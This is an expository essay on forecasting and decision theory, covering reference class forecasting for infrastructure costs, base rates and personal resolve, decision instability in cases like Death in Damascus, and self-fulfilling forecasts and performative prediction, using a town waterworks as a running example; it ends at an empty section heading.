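In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of work, as Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked everyone to write down how long they would take to submit a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, whose own estimate had been as optimistic as the others', realised that about 40% of those teams had never finished. As far as he could recall,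 the rest had taken another seven to ten years. He rated the present team as slightly below average.

The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named the two ways of forecasting. The *inside view* works from the details of the case at hand, and the *outside view* treats the case as one of a class. Kahneman thinks the inside view failed partly because the team had written the easier chapters first. The team also couldn't foresee the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic trouble that would slow the work. Other teams must have had their own troubles, so their completion times already included the delays.

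Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke, and it did come from one man's memory. But the forecast could have been off by years and still justified stopping, since nobody on the team would have agreed to six more years of work with a 40% chance of failure. Kahneman also chose a good reference class by asking about teams at the same stage. If Fox had included teams that gave up in their first month, the prospects would have looked worse than they were.

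*Reference class forecasting* turns the outside view into a procedure. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, gives three steps:

1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Establish how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project in the distribution.

In the longer version in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), forecasters also make their own prediction and estimate how predictable such projects are. They can then move the prediction towards the average of the class:

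corrected forecast = class average + r × (own forecast − class average)

Here r measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well such predictions have distinguished quick projects from slow ones. Suppose the council's engineers expect to build the waterworks in four years, similar works took six years on average, and r is 0.4. The corrected forecast is 6 + 0.4 × (4 − 6) = 5.2 years.

A delay of that size would ruin the plan. Each extra year of building replaces a year of service worth 130 with one worth 60. If building takes T years, the gain over a steady service of 100 during the council's twelve years is

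360 − 70 × T

which comes to 80 if T is 4 and −4 if T is 5.2.

### The record in large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who did most to bring the method into public planning, collected cost data on transport projects spanning 70 years. Adjusted for inflation, construction costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. The forecasts did not become more accurate over that time. Flyvbjerg infers that poor data and crude models can't be the main cause, because the resulting errors would average out near zero and shrink as methods improved. He blames optimism and promoters who knowingly understate costs to win funding.

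In 2004, the UK's transport department began requiring promoters to add an *uplift* to their cost estimates, based on the overruns of past projects. For roads, the uplift was 15% for an even chance of staying within budget and 32% for an 80% chance. Consultants first applied the method to a planned tram line in Edinburgh, whose promoters had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million, giving about £320 million. With the official uplifts for rail, the line needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. Flyvbjerg presents this as a more reliable estimate, but he was writing before the final cost was known.

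Later figures showed that the base rates were themselves uncertain. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which the consultancy Oxford Global Projects wrote using an enlarged version of Flyvbjerg's database, drew on far more projects. In this table, half of the projects had an overrun no higher than the median, and 80% had one no higher than the 80th percentile:

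| | Projects, 2004 | Median | 80th percentile | Projects, 2020 | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 117 | 20% | 62% |

The median overrun for rail fell by half. The first 46 projects may have been unusual, or the newer data may include different kinds of railway. Either way, a promoter who used the 2004 figure to get an even chance of staying within budget would have added about twice as much as the later data suggest. For roads, the median barely changed, but the 80th percentile rose by 15 points.

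The average matters more than the median when comparing plans, as De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) argue in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, their independent review of the update. A few disastrous projects can raise the average far above the typical result. For building projects such as stations and museums, the median delay was 5% but the average was 32%, even after the analysts left out the most extreme results at both ends. The waterworks would still gain 66 if it took 5% longer than four years, but it would lose about 10 if it took 32% longer.

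An uplift also has to match the kind of estimate it is added to. At the time of the review, the official uplifts for projects about to receive final approval were 3% for roads and 4% for conventional rail, but the update found average overruns of 22% and 30% at that stage. De Reyck and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because officials usually applied their uplifts to estimates that already allowed for known risks, while the update used costs without those allowances. Such allowances are less common at the earliest stage, where the official uplifts of 44% for roads and 66% for rail were much closer to the update's 48% and 56%.

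### Whether the method improves forecasts

Large overruns show that the old forecasts were bad, but they don't show that reference class forecasts are better. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on the method in *Reference class forecasting* (2025) and found generally favourable results, with important exceptions. Bayram and Al-Jibouri tested it on 420 public buildings in Turkey. It gave the most accurate forecasts before the design stage, but other statistical models did better once detailed estimates were available. Park compared 107 British and American projects and also favoured the method. But the British projects used reference classes and the American ones used computer simulation, so other differences between the two countries could explain the result.

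Some studies of reference class forecasting are less favourable. Fridgeirsson saw no urgent need for it on Icelandic transport projects, where forecasts were already fairly accurate. Themsen followed a Danish megaproject over several years and found that the method didn't improve its cost estimates. He thinks it is naive to expect a statistical correction to work when the people producing the figures have their own interests in the result. In 2017, Prater, Kirytopoulos and Ma looked for statistically validated research on the method's effectiveness and found none outside engineering.

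Better cost forecasts don't guarantee better choices. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan examined 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed. Reference class forecasts would have stopped some dams that lost money, but they would also have stopped some that were worth building, and the projects as a whole would have performed no better. A council that adds a large uplift to every plan's cost estimate will likewise reject some good waterworks along with the bad ones.

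De Reyck and colleagues considered the 2020 analysis rigorous on the whole but asked for direct tests. One would compare officials' forecasts since 2004 with the projects' final costs. Another would calculate the uplifts from some of the projects and check them against the rest. Without such a check, uplifts could describe past projects well but still predict new ones badly.

People may also change their behaviour once they know about the uplift. ITF (2015), the transport forum linked to the OECD, warned that simplistic use of the method could make estimates less accurate, and noted that the UK had questioned the uplift because it encouraged higher spending. Contractors tend to spend a reserve if they know it is there. According to several papers that Cantarelli and colleagues cite, sponsors can also submit a lower initial estimate because they expect the uplift to raise the budget. Past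 overruns then stop being a guide to future ones because the uplift has changed the behaviour that produced them, as Lucas argued about economic policy. Flyvbjerg recommends tight contracts to limit overspending. Where promoters misrepresent costs on purpose, he also wants penalties, since a better method won't help people who don't want accurate forecasts.

### Believing that you will beat the odds

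A base rate can seem irrelevant when success depends on your own effort. Suppose 10 of every 100 smokers who resolve to quit are still not smoking a year later. A smoker who makes the same resolution tonight might wonder whether she can reasonably believe she will succeed.

Berislav Marušić argues in *Evidence and Agency* (2015) that she can. Stopping is difficult but up to her, so she should settle whether she will stop by considering her reasons for stopping. If she instead predicted her behaviour as she might predict the weather, she would be avoiding a decision that is hers to make. Marušić applies the same argument to promises. A couple who marry know that many marriages end. If they had to believe what the statistics suggest, their vows would seem either insincere or irresponsible, and neither is asking the other to promise merely to *try* to stay together.

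Evidentialists hold that a belief is rational only if the believer's evidence supports it. A strong reason to stop smoking is not evidence that someone will stop. The 90 smokers who failed had good reasons too, and most presumably meant to stop, so the base rate already includes the effect of sincere intentions. The smoker may still be an exception, but to believe this rationally she needs to know of something that sets her apart, such as a treatment most of the others didn't try.

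Evidentialists can also deny that an intention requires a belief in success. Michael Bratman gives the example of a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, though he knows he may forget and ride past. Similarly, the smoker can intend to quit and try as hard as she can while thinking that she will probably fail. It is less clear that a couple could tell each other at their wedding that they will try but will probably fail, so Marušić's argument seems stronger for promises than for private resolutions.

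The disagreement becomes practical when she makes other choices that depend on her success. Suppose an insurer offers to pay her 300 if she is still not smoking in a year, provided she pays 100 if she is. If the offer itself wouldn't affect her chances, then at the base rate it is worth

0.1 × 300 − 0.9 × 100 = −60

If she is certain of success, the same offer looks like a sure gain of 300. Her reasons for wanting to stop don't seem to make it a good bet.

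Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul defend a middle position in *Grit* (2019), a paper about persevering with long and difficult goals. Suppose a novelist has received twenty rejections. Morton and Paul accept that the rejections are real evidence that she won't succeed. But evidence rarely settles exactly how much confidence she should lose, or how soon. They think she can reasonably require more evidence than a detached observer would before she gives up hope, because people who lose confidence at every setback seldom finish anything hard. But she shouldn't hold out against overwhelming evidence, and the same policy may be irrational for someone in severe poverty, who can't afford to spend years on a failure.

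The evidentialists seem to be right about deciding whether to *start* a plan, leaving aside whether people can assign probabilities to their own choices at all. Morton and Paul's leeway is for interpreting ambiguous setbacks, and a success rate of 10 in 100 isn't very ambiguous. Marušić's argument covers only what is up to the person deciding. The council can resolve to finish the waterworks, but the contractor could still go bankrupt or the voters could elect a different council.

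### Settling which class applies

Someone who dislikes a base rate can usually find another reference class with a rate they prefer. Supporters of the waterworks will mention that 17 out of 20 towns finished, and opponents will mention that the council finished six out of ten of its own projects. *The Outside View isn’t magic* (2017), a post on an online forum, calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis".

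One remedy is to use several reference classes from the start. Kahneman gave this advice in a 2023 interview quoted by the blog Conversable Economist. If the classes give similar forecasts, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster has more thinking to do. The council's two classes lead to opposite conclusions about whether to build, so it shouldn't publish either figure alone.

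Forecasters also have to decide how narrow a class should be. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam studied 52 projects and found that matching on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but left fewer projects in each class, which made the results less reliable. For unprecedented projects, a forecaster may have to match on novelty instead of type. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so Brown, Lux and Cowan suggest comparing a proposed plant with other projects of similar novelty and complexity.

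The 2020 update used statistical tests to decide which projects belonged in the same reference class. It kept bridges and tunnels together because their overruns didn't differ significantly. It recommended a separate British class for road costs, where it had about 200 British projects, but an international class for bridges and tunnels, where it had only six. De Reyck and colleagues point out that such tests can miss a large difference when the sample is small. Two kinds of project can also have the same median overrun but very different chances of disaster. The update treats a class of fewer than 20 projects as too small for proper forecasting. By that standard, the council's own ten projects are too few, and the 20 towns are barely enough.

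Before anyone looks up a frequency, the council can also agree on what would justify departing from it. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) explains that the method assumes a project will do no better and no worse than similar past ones, and that forecasters make any adjustment from there. Flyvbjerg would allow a lower uplift only if managers had evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than the managers of the past projects did. The consultants in Edinburgh applied a similar test to the city's tram. They said that advanced risk analysis might have justified a smaller uplift, but the promoters hadn't done any, so the case for reducing it was weak. A promoter can't justify an adjustment just by saying that her project is different, since every project is different in some way.

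You can adjust from a base rate and still take the details into account. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) recommends giving more weight to an analysis of a project's specific risks as the project advances and its promoters get better at estimating. Some uplift should remain even then, to cover risks nobody has thought of.

The most reliable way to end the argument over which class a case belongs to is to find out why the cases in a class turned out as they did. *The Outside View isn’t magic* illustrates this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a ministry rewards schools for higher test scores, the schools will find ways to raise scores without teaching better. Once we understand this, we can ask whether the people under a new target can manipulate it and would gain by doing so, instead of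 debating whether it belongs in the same class as school tests. A shoe manufacturer, for example, has little reason to falsify its sales just to change a central bank's estimate of national output.

The council could examine its four abandoned projects in the same way. Suppose it finds that three of them ended when councillors cut their funding at an annual budget vote. If the council borrows the full cost of the waterworks before building starts, under a contract that forbids any other use of the money, that cause no longer applies. Its own history would then suggest a completion rate of up to 90%, or somewhat less if the three projects might have failed later for other reasons. If the waterworks would also depend on annual votes, 60% is the more relevant figure, unless the towns that finished theirs faced annual votes too.

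## When deciding or forecasting changes the odds

Deciding sometimes changes the council's chance of finishing. So far the council has treated that chance, whether 60% or 90%, as a number it could look up and then act on. If someone has already predicted what the council will do, the way the council is leaning is evidence of what they predicted. If the council publishes its estimate, staff and contractors may read it and behave differently.

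Causal decision theorists such as Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, think people should choose acts that cause good outcomes even when those acts are signs of bad outcomes they don't cause. They calculate the expected value of an act A as

U(A) = sum over K of P(K) × u(A, K)

where each K is one way the results could depend on the actor's choice, and u(A, K) is the value of doing A if K is true. The difficulty is that P(K) can change while the actor is making up its mind.

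### An appointment in Aleppo

Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought an old story into decision theory in 1978. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because his appointment book listed the man in Aleppo.

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, uses the version in which the man knows how the book works. It names a city, chosen weeks ago on the basis of reliable predictions, and he dies only if he is in that city. Nothing he does tonight can change the entry. Suppose the book is right 90% of the time whichever city he chooses, and count survival as 1 and death as 0. If p is his probability of going to Aleppo, his probability that the book says Aleppo is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which comes to 0.1 +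 0.8p. He survives in Aleppo only if the book says Damascus, and the other way round, so

value of Aleppo = 0.9 − 0.8p

value of Damascus = 0.1 + 0.8p

While he is sure he will stay, Aleppo looks better by 0.9 to 0.1, but once he has decided to leave, Damascus looks better by the same margin. The two are equal only at p = 0.5.

This is a *self-frustrating decision*, in which expecting to take an option makes it look worse than the alternative. The town could face one in ordinary circumstances. Suppose the main pipe can follow a northern or a southern route, and a land speculator has already bought fields on whichever route he predicted the council would choose. The more the council leans north, the more likely he is to own the northern fields and demand a high price for them.

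A disadvantage to one option shifts the point at which the two are equally good, and a large enough disadvantage removes the problem. If the journey lowers the value of going to Aleppo by 0.2, Aleppo is worth 0.7 − 0.8p, and the two cities are equal at p = 0.375, where each is worth 0.4. If the predictor is right with probability a, a man who expects to stay will find Aleppo better by at most 2a − 1 before subtracting the journey, so he can stay if the journey lowers its value by more than that. For Death's book, the threshold is 0.8. For a speculator who guesses the council's choices correctly 60% of the time, it is only 0.2, so a moderate difference in building costs would settle the route.

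The opposite case is a *self-reinforcing decision*, in which expecting to take an option makes it look better than its rival. Suppose a manufacturer has already stocked spare parts for either the red pump or the blue one, whichever it predicted the council would buy, and its predictions are also right 90% of the time. A pump is worth 1 with parts in stock and 0 without. If q is the council's probability of buying red, red is worth 0.1 + 0.8q and blue is worth 0.9 − 0.8q. The two values are again equal when q is one half, but now a slight lean towards red makes red look better, which leads the council to lean further towards it.

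A decision can also be self-reinforcing because of what the actor values. Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* describes someone who must choose which of two embryos to bring to life and who believes that only the well-being of actual people counts. Whichever embryo she chooses will become an actual person with a good life, so choosing it will turn out to have been better than choosing the other.

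### Waiting for beliefs to settle

Richard Jeffrey suggested that people should choose only what they could still endorse after choosing it. An option is *ratifiable* if it looks at least as good as every alternative on the supposition that you have decided on it. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, gives a formula for the value an option X would have once you had chosen Y:

U_Y(X) = sum over K of P(K given Y) × u(X, K)

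X is ratifiable if U_X(X) is at least U_X(Y) for every alternative Y. In the pump case, both pumps pass this test, so the council can't use it to choose between them. In the Damascus case, neither city passes, because the chosen city is always worth 0.1 and the other 0.9.

Harper pointed out that tossing a fair coin is ratifiable in Death in Damascus. If the book can't predict the coin, the man survives half the time, instead of one time in ten when he chooses predictably. The council could also toss a coin for the pipe route, which would leave the speculator with the wrong fields half the time. Paul Weirich imagined a Death who would know about the coin and hunt the man down for using it. Armendt thinks choosing at random is a good idea where the problem allows it, but he warns against "solving" a problem by adding an option.

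A more general answer, which Brian Skyrms developed and Frank Arntzenius and Joyce later defended in their own versions, is to keep deliberating until your beliefs stop changing. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, describes the process as a loop:

1. Work out the value of each option from your present beliefs.
2. Become more confident that you will take the best one.
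3. Revise your beliefs about the world to match.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

The resting point is a *deliberational equilibrium*, where every option you might still take has the same value, so your leanings give you no further reason to change your mind.

Whether the man reaches it depends on how strongly he reacts. Suppose that on each round he adds to p some multiple k of Aleppo's advantage over Damascus, which is 0.8 − 1.6p. Starting from p = 0:

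| k | Successive values of p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 0.4, 0.48, 0.496 | approaches 0.5 from below |
| 1 | 0, 0.8, 0.32, 0.608, 0.435 | overshoots by less each time and approaches 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | swings for ever |

According to Armendt, a man who adjusted continuously would always settle, and one who adjusts in steps will also settle if he reacts less strongly over time.

At p = 0.5 the man is indifferent, so he picks a city arbitrarily. That seems right for him, since his options are equally bad. An arbitrary choice seems harder to accept in Andy Egan's case of Mary, who is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. She thinks she is a good shot, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim. If h is her probability that she would hit, shooting is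 worth 20h − 10. While she expects not to shoot, h may be 80%, which makes shooting worth +6. Once she intends to shoot, she has evidence that she has the lesion, so h may fall to 20%, which makes shooting worth −6.

Egan concluded that causal decision theory wrongly recommends that Mary shoot. Armendt replies that the theory recommends shooting only on her initial beliefs, and recommends refraining as soon as those beliefs change. On his view, Egan's objection relies on a recommendation based on what Mary believed before she knew which way she was leaning. This answers the objection as Egan stated it, but a weaker one remains. If Mary keeps deliberating until she is indifferent, shooting and refraining are tied, so the theory still permits her to shoot. Anyone who thinks shooting is plainly irrational will want the theory to rule it out.

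Self-reinforcing decisions have a different problem. Deliberation can settle on more than one option, so the council could end up certain of red or certain of blue. Suppose the blue pump is better in itself by 0.2, making it worth 1.1 − 0.8q. The two pumps are then equal at q = 0.625. A council that begins 70% confident of buying red will become certain of red, worth 0.9 on average, though a council that had always expected to buy blue would get 1.1. Switching to blue on the last day wouldn't help, because the manufacturer has probably stocked the red parts, and a blue pump would then be worth only 0.3. The council needed to show a preference for blue before the manufacturer placed its order.

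Gallow notes that defenders of this method disagree on this point. Skyrms and Joyce let the answer depend on the actor's initial beliefs. Arntzenius thinks some equilibria are better than others and accepts an option only if at least one of the best equilibria gives it a positive probability.

### Should your expectations about yourself matter?

The two councils in the pump case could want the same things and have the same engineering reports, yet under causal decision theory one should buy red and the other blue. Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, call this feature of causal decision theory Decision Dependence. A theory has it if what you ought to do at a certain time, in light of your beliefs, sometimes depends on what you believe you will do at that time. They argue against causal decision theory.

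Gallow also finds the feature troubling. He thinks a theory that permits you to do something shouldn't withdraw the permission as soon as you use it. Causal decision theory does this in Death in Damascus, at least for someone who hasn't reached equilibrium. A causal decision theorist can answer that the man's intention to leave is evidence about the book, and that advice ought to change when the evidence does. This reasonably explains why the advice changes, but it doesn't resolve the practical complaint that the man can't act on any of it.

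Gallow calls a decision theory *stable* if its ranking of options depends only on how good each option would be in each state of the world and how likely each state is given each choice. For example, a stable theory could count an option as rational if at least one equilibrium gives it a positive probability. A stable theory's advice stays the same whatever you expect to do. But Gallow proves that, given some modest assumptions, no stable theory can keep a causal version of the *Sure Thing Principle*, which most people would be reluctant to give up. Under this principle, if an event doesn't depend on your choice and two options are equally rational supposing it doesn't happen, you may compare them purely on the supposition that it does. For instance, if you would neither gain nor lose from a bet should the world end tonight, you can decide whether to take it by assuming that the world won't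 end.

The problems for the other side appear when there are three options. Gallow describes three boxes, A, B and C, filled by someone who predicts your choice with 80% reliability. Whichever box the predictor expects you to take, the next box in the cycle A to B to C to A contains $100, and the remaining one contains a bill for $100. If you may choose only between A and B, B is worth $70 more than A whatever you expect to do. Likewise, C is better than B, and A is better than C.

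Suppose you must first accept or refuse one box and, if you refuse, choose between the other two. If the first offer is A, you foresee that you would take C if you refused, and since A beats C, you accept A. If the first offer is B, you would take A if you refused, and since B beats A, you accept B. Likewise, you accept C if it is offered first. Whoever sets the order of the offers therefore decides what you get, and you would pay to have the order changed. If a council voted on contractors this way, a chairman who set the order would have a great deal of power.

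Gallow doesn't conclude that causal decision theory is false. He compares the sequence of choices to overgrazing a common field, with your successive selves as the farmers. Each choice is reasonable when you make it, but together they turn out worse than a sequence you could have bound yourself to follow.

Hare and Hedden discuss similar decisions, but Greg Lauro and Huttegger (2020), in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory*, reply that *structural instability* undermines their argument. A process is structurally unstable if its overall shape depends on details that the description of the problem leaves open. The man who swings forever between 0 and 1 is a simple example, because he would eventually settle if he reacted even slightly less strongly. When such details determine how deliberation ends, it is hard to blame causal decision theory for one particular ending. Some defenders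 even use Decision Dependence, as Fusco does in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* to answer a dilemma about deterministic laws that Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga raised against the theory.

### A safe third option

The council might also be able to lay its pipe under a road it already owns. That would cost more than a fair price for either field, but no speculator could profit from it. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells studied a choice of this kind, in which you may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater put $100 in B if he expected you to take A, and $100 in A if he expected you to take B. If he expected you to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

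Spencer and Wells think you should take the envelope. If the Frustrater is right 90% of the time, people who take a box get at most $10 on average. But causal decision theory seems to forbid taking the envelope. The boxes contain $100 together, so whatever you believe about the prediction, at least one of them has an expected value of $50 or more. Continued deliberation makes things worse by driving your probability of taking the envelope to zero.

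Solomon argues that the attraction of the envelope is ordinary aversion to risk. He uses a theory of Lara Buchak's, which starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person might have r(p) = p². Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. Either box then gives you at least $50 with probability 0.75 and $100 with probability 0.25, so it is worth

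0.75² × 50 + 0.25² × 50 = 31.25

which is less than 40. A causal decision theorist who accepts risk aversion can therefore take the envelope, and one who considers risk aversion irrational can dismiss the attraction as a mistake.

The envelope is still slightly self-frustrating, because if you become sure that the Frustrater predicted it, you should take a box, since each one then certainly contains $50. With the same r, and if he is equally likely to have predicted either box, a box is worth 25 × (1 + e²), where e is your probability that he predicted the envelope. This exceeds 40 once e is above about 77%. So a cautious person can commit to the envelope without regret if the Frustrater is right 75% of the time, but not if he is right 90% of the time. Solomon accepts that his approach makes the envelope permissible in some cases and never makes it the only rational choice for everyone. The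 council's safe route looks better than the envelope, because the road's extra cost is fixed and the council can end the problem by checking the land registry to find out what the speculator did.

### Probabilities for your own acts

Deliberating until beliefs settle requires the man in Damascus to have a value for p. If Levi was right that nobody can predict a choice while still making it, the man can't use this method.

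Joyce gives two replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The first is that causal decision theory's rule can be stated without p. In evidential decision theory, its main rival, an act's value depends on how likely good outcomes are *given* the act, and the standard definition of that probability divides by the probability of the act. The causal formula uses the probability of each K instead. This reply is correct but only partly helpful, because those probabilities change with p in a case like Death in Damascus.

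In his second reply, Joyce defends such probabilities directly. He argues that someone who regards herself as free needn't match her beliefs about her own acts to the evidence she had beforehand, because her decision is new evidence. Her decision to go to Aleppo is an excellent reason to believe she will go, even if she has never left Damascus. Joyce's principle covers acts but not their results, so the council could be confident that it will vote yes tonight but would still have to consider the base rate of finishing.

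Philosophers usually test these ideas on unhappy cases like Professor Procrastinate's. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) starts from happier cases, in which you predict you will do what you have strong reason to do, and hopes to use them to find what goes wrong in the unhappy ones. The happier cases are more common and don't seem puzzling. Someone who says "I'll be there at six", for example, is usually deciding and predicting at once.

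A practical actor can avoid part of the dispute. Even if the council can't assign a probability to its own vote, the speculator did, and the council can ask what a well-informed outsider would have expected it to do.

### When the forecast itself has effects

In all these cases, deciding changes what the actor should believe without changing what the belief is about. Gallow illustrates this in *Decision and foreknowledge* with two boxes. If a predictor expected you to take the left one, both contain $100, and if he expected you to take the right one, both contain $10. As you lean left, you rightly become more confident that the boxes contain $100. But both contain the same amount, so taking the left one gets you nothing extra. An evidential decision theorist who was certain the prediction was correct would pay up to $90 to take the left box instead of the right, though someone who could see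 inside both would think the money wasted.

A published forecast is different because people act on it. Some social scientists once argued that this made accurate public forecasts impossible, since people who learn a forecast will react in ways that falsify it. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that the conclusion doesn't follow. Let R(x) be what happens after a forecaster publishes x. The forecaster needs a *self-consistent forecast*, a number x* that comes true once people have responded to it:

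R(x*) = x*

Suppose forecasts and results both lie between 0 and 100, and R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. At x = 0 the result can't be below the forecast, and at x = 100 it can't be above it. The two must therefore be equal for at least one forecast in that range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for several quantities at once.

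Simon applied this to elections. Suppose a candidate would win 56% of the vote if nobody published a poll, but she loses half a point for every point above 50 that a published poll gives her, because some voters like to help an underdog. A poll of 56% would produce a result of 53%. A pollster who published 54% would be right, since the candidate would then lose two of her 56 points. If voters preferred to join a winner and she gained half a point instead, the pollster would have to publish 62% to be right.

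The proof shows that a self-consistent forecast exists, but the forecaster must know R to find it. Pollsters know how people say they will vote, but much less about how each possible headline would change that. Continuity can also fail. If a forecast of victory keeps a candidate's supporters at home and she loses, while a forecast of defeat brings them all out and she wins, neither forecast can come true. The man in Damascus similarly has no single city he can settle on. If voters respond gradually to a published probability of victory, a forecaster who could publish one might still find a value that works, as the man does at p = 0.5.

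### Warnings

Suppose the town's engineers expect burst pipes to cost 30 next winter if nobody does anything about it. Residents who hear a forecast f insulate their pipes, and the more alarming the forecast, the more they insulate, so the loss is

30 − f/2

If the engineers publish a forecast of 30, the loss is 15, and they appear to have exaggerated. Suppose they then publish each year's loss as the next year's forecast. A forecast of 15 leads to a loss of 22.5, a forecast of 22.5 leads to 18.75, and a forecast of 18.75 leads to 20.625. The forecasts approach 20, alternating above and below it and halving the error each time. A forecast of 20 is self-consistent because it leads to a loss of 30 − 20/2 = 20.

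But the engineers may care more about protecting the pipes than about forecasting accurately. A forecast of 40 would reduce the loss to 10, and 60 would reduce it to nothing, so the forecast that comes true is not the one that prevents the most damage. Insulation also costs money, which limits how much exaggeration is worthwhile. If residents spend f²/160 on it, the loss and the insulation together cost 22.5 after a forecast of 20, 20 after a forecast of 40, and 22.5 after a forecast of 60.

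On these figures, exaggerating to 40 saves 2.5 in a single winter. It would save less if the engineers did it every year, because residents would notice. Once residents halve every forecast, the loss becomes 30 − f/4, and the self-consistent forecast rises to 24. An engineer who inherited that reputation and told the truth would see losses 4 higher than if her predecessors had been accurate. She would do better to publish 20 along with 30, the loss if nobody acted. Publishing both figures would show residents why the insulation matters, and it may protect her from the complaint, after a mild loss, that the warning was needless.

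### Performative prediction

Computer scientists now study the same problem for models that companies train and retrain on data. A bank may use a model to predict which borrowers will default, and charge those borrowers more, which makes them likelier to default. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt called this *performative prediction* in a paper of that name in 2020. Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data people generate when that model is in use, and ℓ for the penalty for a prediction error. The *performative risk* is the average penalty a model suffers on the data it brings about:

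PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would predict better on the data that result from using it. A stable model corresponds to a self-consistent forecast or a deliberational equilibrium, because retraining it on those data does not change it.

Perdomo and his co-authors proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

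ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the average penalty curves upwards as the model moves away from its best settings, and β measures how fast the slope of the penalty can change. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the forecast of burst pipes, γ and β are equal if the penalty is squared error, and ε is one half because the loss changes by half as much as the forecast. The condition therefore holds, and each revision halves the error.

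If residents reacted twice as strongly, so that the loss was 40 − f, the condition would fail. The self-consistent forecast would still be 20, but a forecast of 30 would lead to a loss of 10, and a forecast of 10 would lead to a loss of 30. Engineers who started at 30 and used each year's loss as the next forecast would therefore be wrong every year. They could avoid this by publishing the average of last year's forecast and last year's loss, which is 20. The man in Damascus can likewise stop swinging back and forth by reacting less strongly.

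Convergence doesn't make the final forecast a good one, though, and neither does optimality. Suppose the chance that the new waterworks is finished depends on its published chance f, because skilled staff leave a project they expect to fail:

chance of completion = 0.2 + 0.5f

The self-consistent forecast is 40%. But if the council rewards its forecasters for a low average squared error, their best forecast, the performatively optimal one, is zero. The average squared error is 0.2 + 0.1f, which is 0.24 for the honest forecast and 0.20 for a forecast of zero. Publishing zero makes the outcome easier to predict because it lowers the project's chance of completion from 40% to 20%.

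A council that lied in the other direction and published 100% would raise the chance of finishing to 70%. If it kept the old pumps, so that building was worthwhile only above a two-thirds chance of finishing, building would have an expected gain of 8 over a steady service, excluding the cost of keeping the pumps. At the honest forecast of 40%, it would have an expected loss of 64. The plan would be worth starting only if the staff believed something false, and it would fail when they found out. The council would do better to change how people respond. If bonuses for staying raised the 0.2 to 0.45, the self-consistent forecast would rise from 40% to 90%. This increase is twice the direct effect of the bonuses because each improvement in the forecast persuades more people to stay.

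In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo showed that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the results. A forecast counts as accurate here if a chosen set of statistical tests can't distinguish the predicted outcomes from the real ones. He also showed that such predictions are often undesirable. Public forecasts therefore don't have to be wrong, contrary to an old worry, but an accurate forecaster may have helped to bring about something bad.

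Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues found the same danger in medicine in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). Suppose a model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die soon, and doctors stop giving those patients radiotherapy because it seems futile. If fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, these patients die sooner than they would have with it, and the model still ranks patients correctly by how long they live. A hospital that checked only the model's predictions after introducing it would see nothing wrong. To find the harm, it would have to compare how long similar patients live when their doctors use the model and when they don't.

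## When the plan changes what you value

A plan can change the value of an outcome as well as its probability. Suppose the council promises residents water worth 130 a year, then cancels the project, and the old works keeps supplying water worth 100. Residents may now be disappointed with water that used to satisfy them, even though their tastes haven't changed. The promise raised their *reference point*, the level that determines whether an outcome feels like a gain or a loss.

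Living with a new works could also change residents' tastes. Those who now care mostly about water pressure might stop noticing it after some years of good pressure and care more about flavour. The council would then have two scales for ranking outcomes and would have to decide which to use. If only the reference point moved, it could still rank every outcome on one scale, as long as it counted the disappointment.

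### Expectations as reference points

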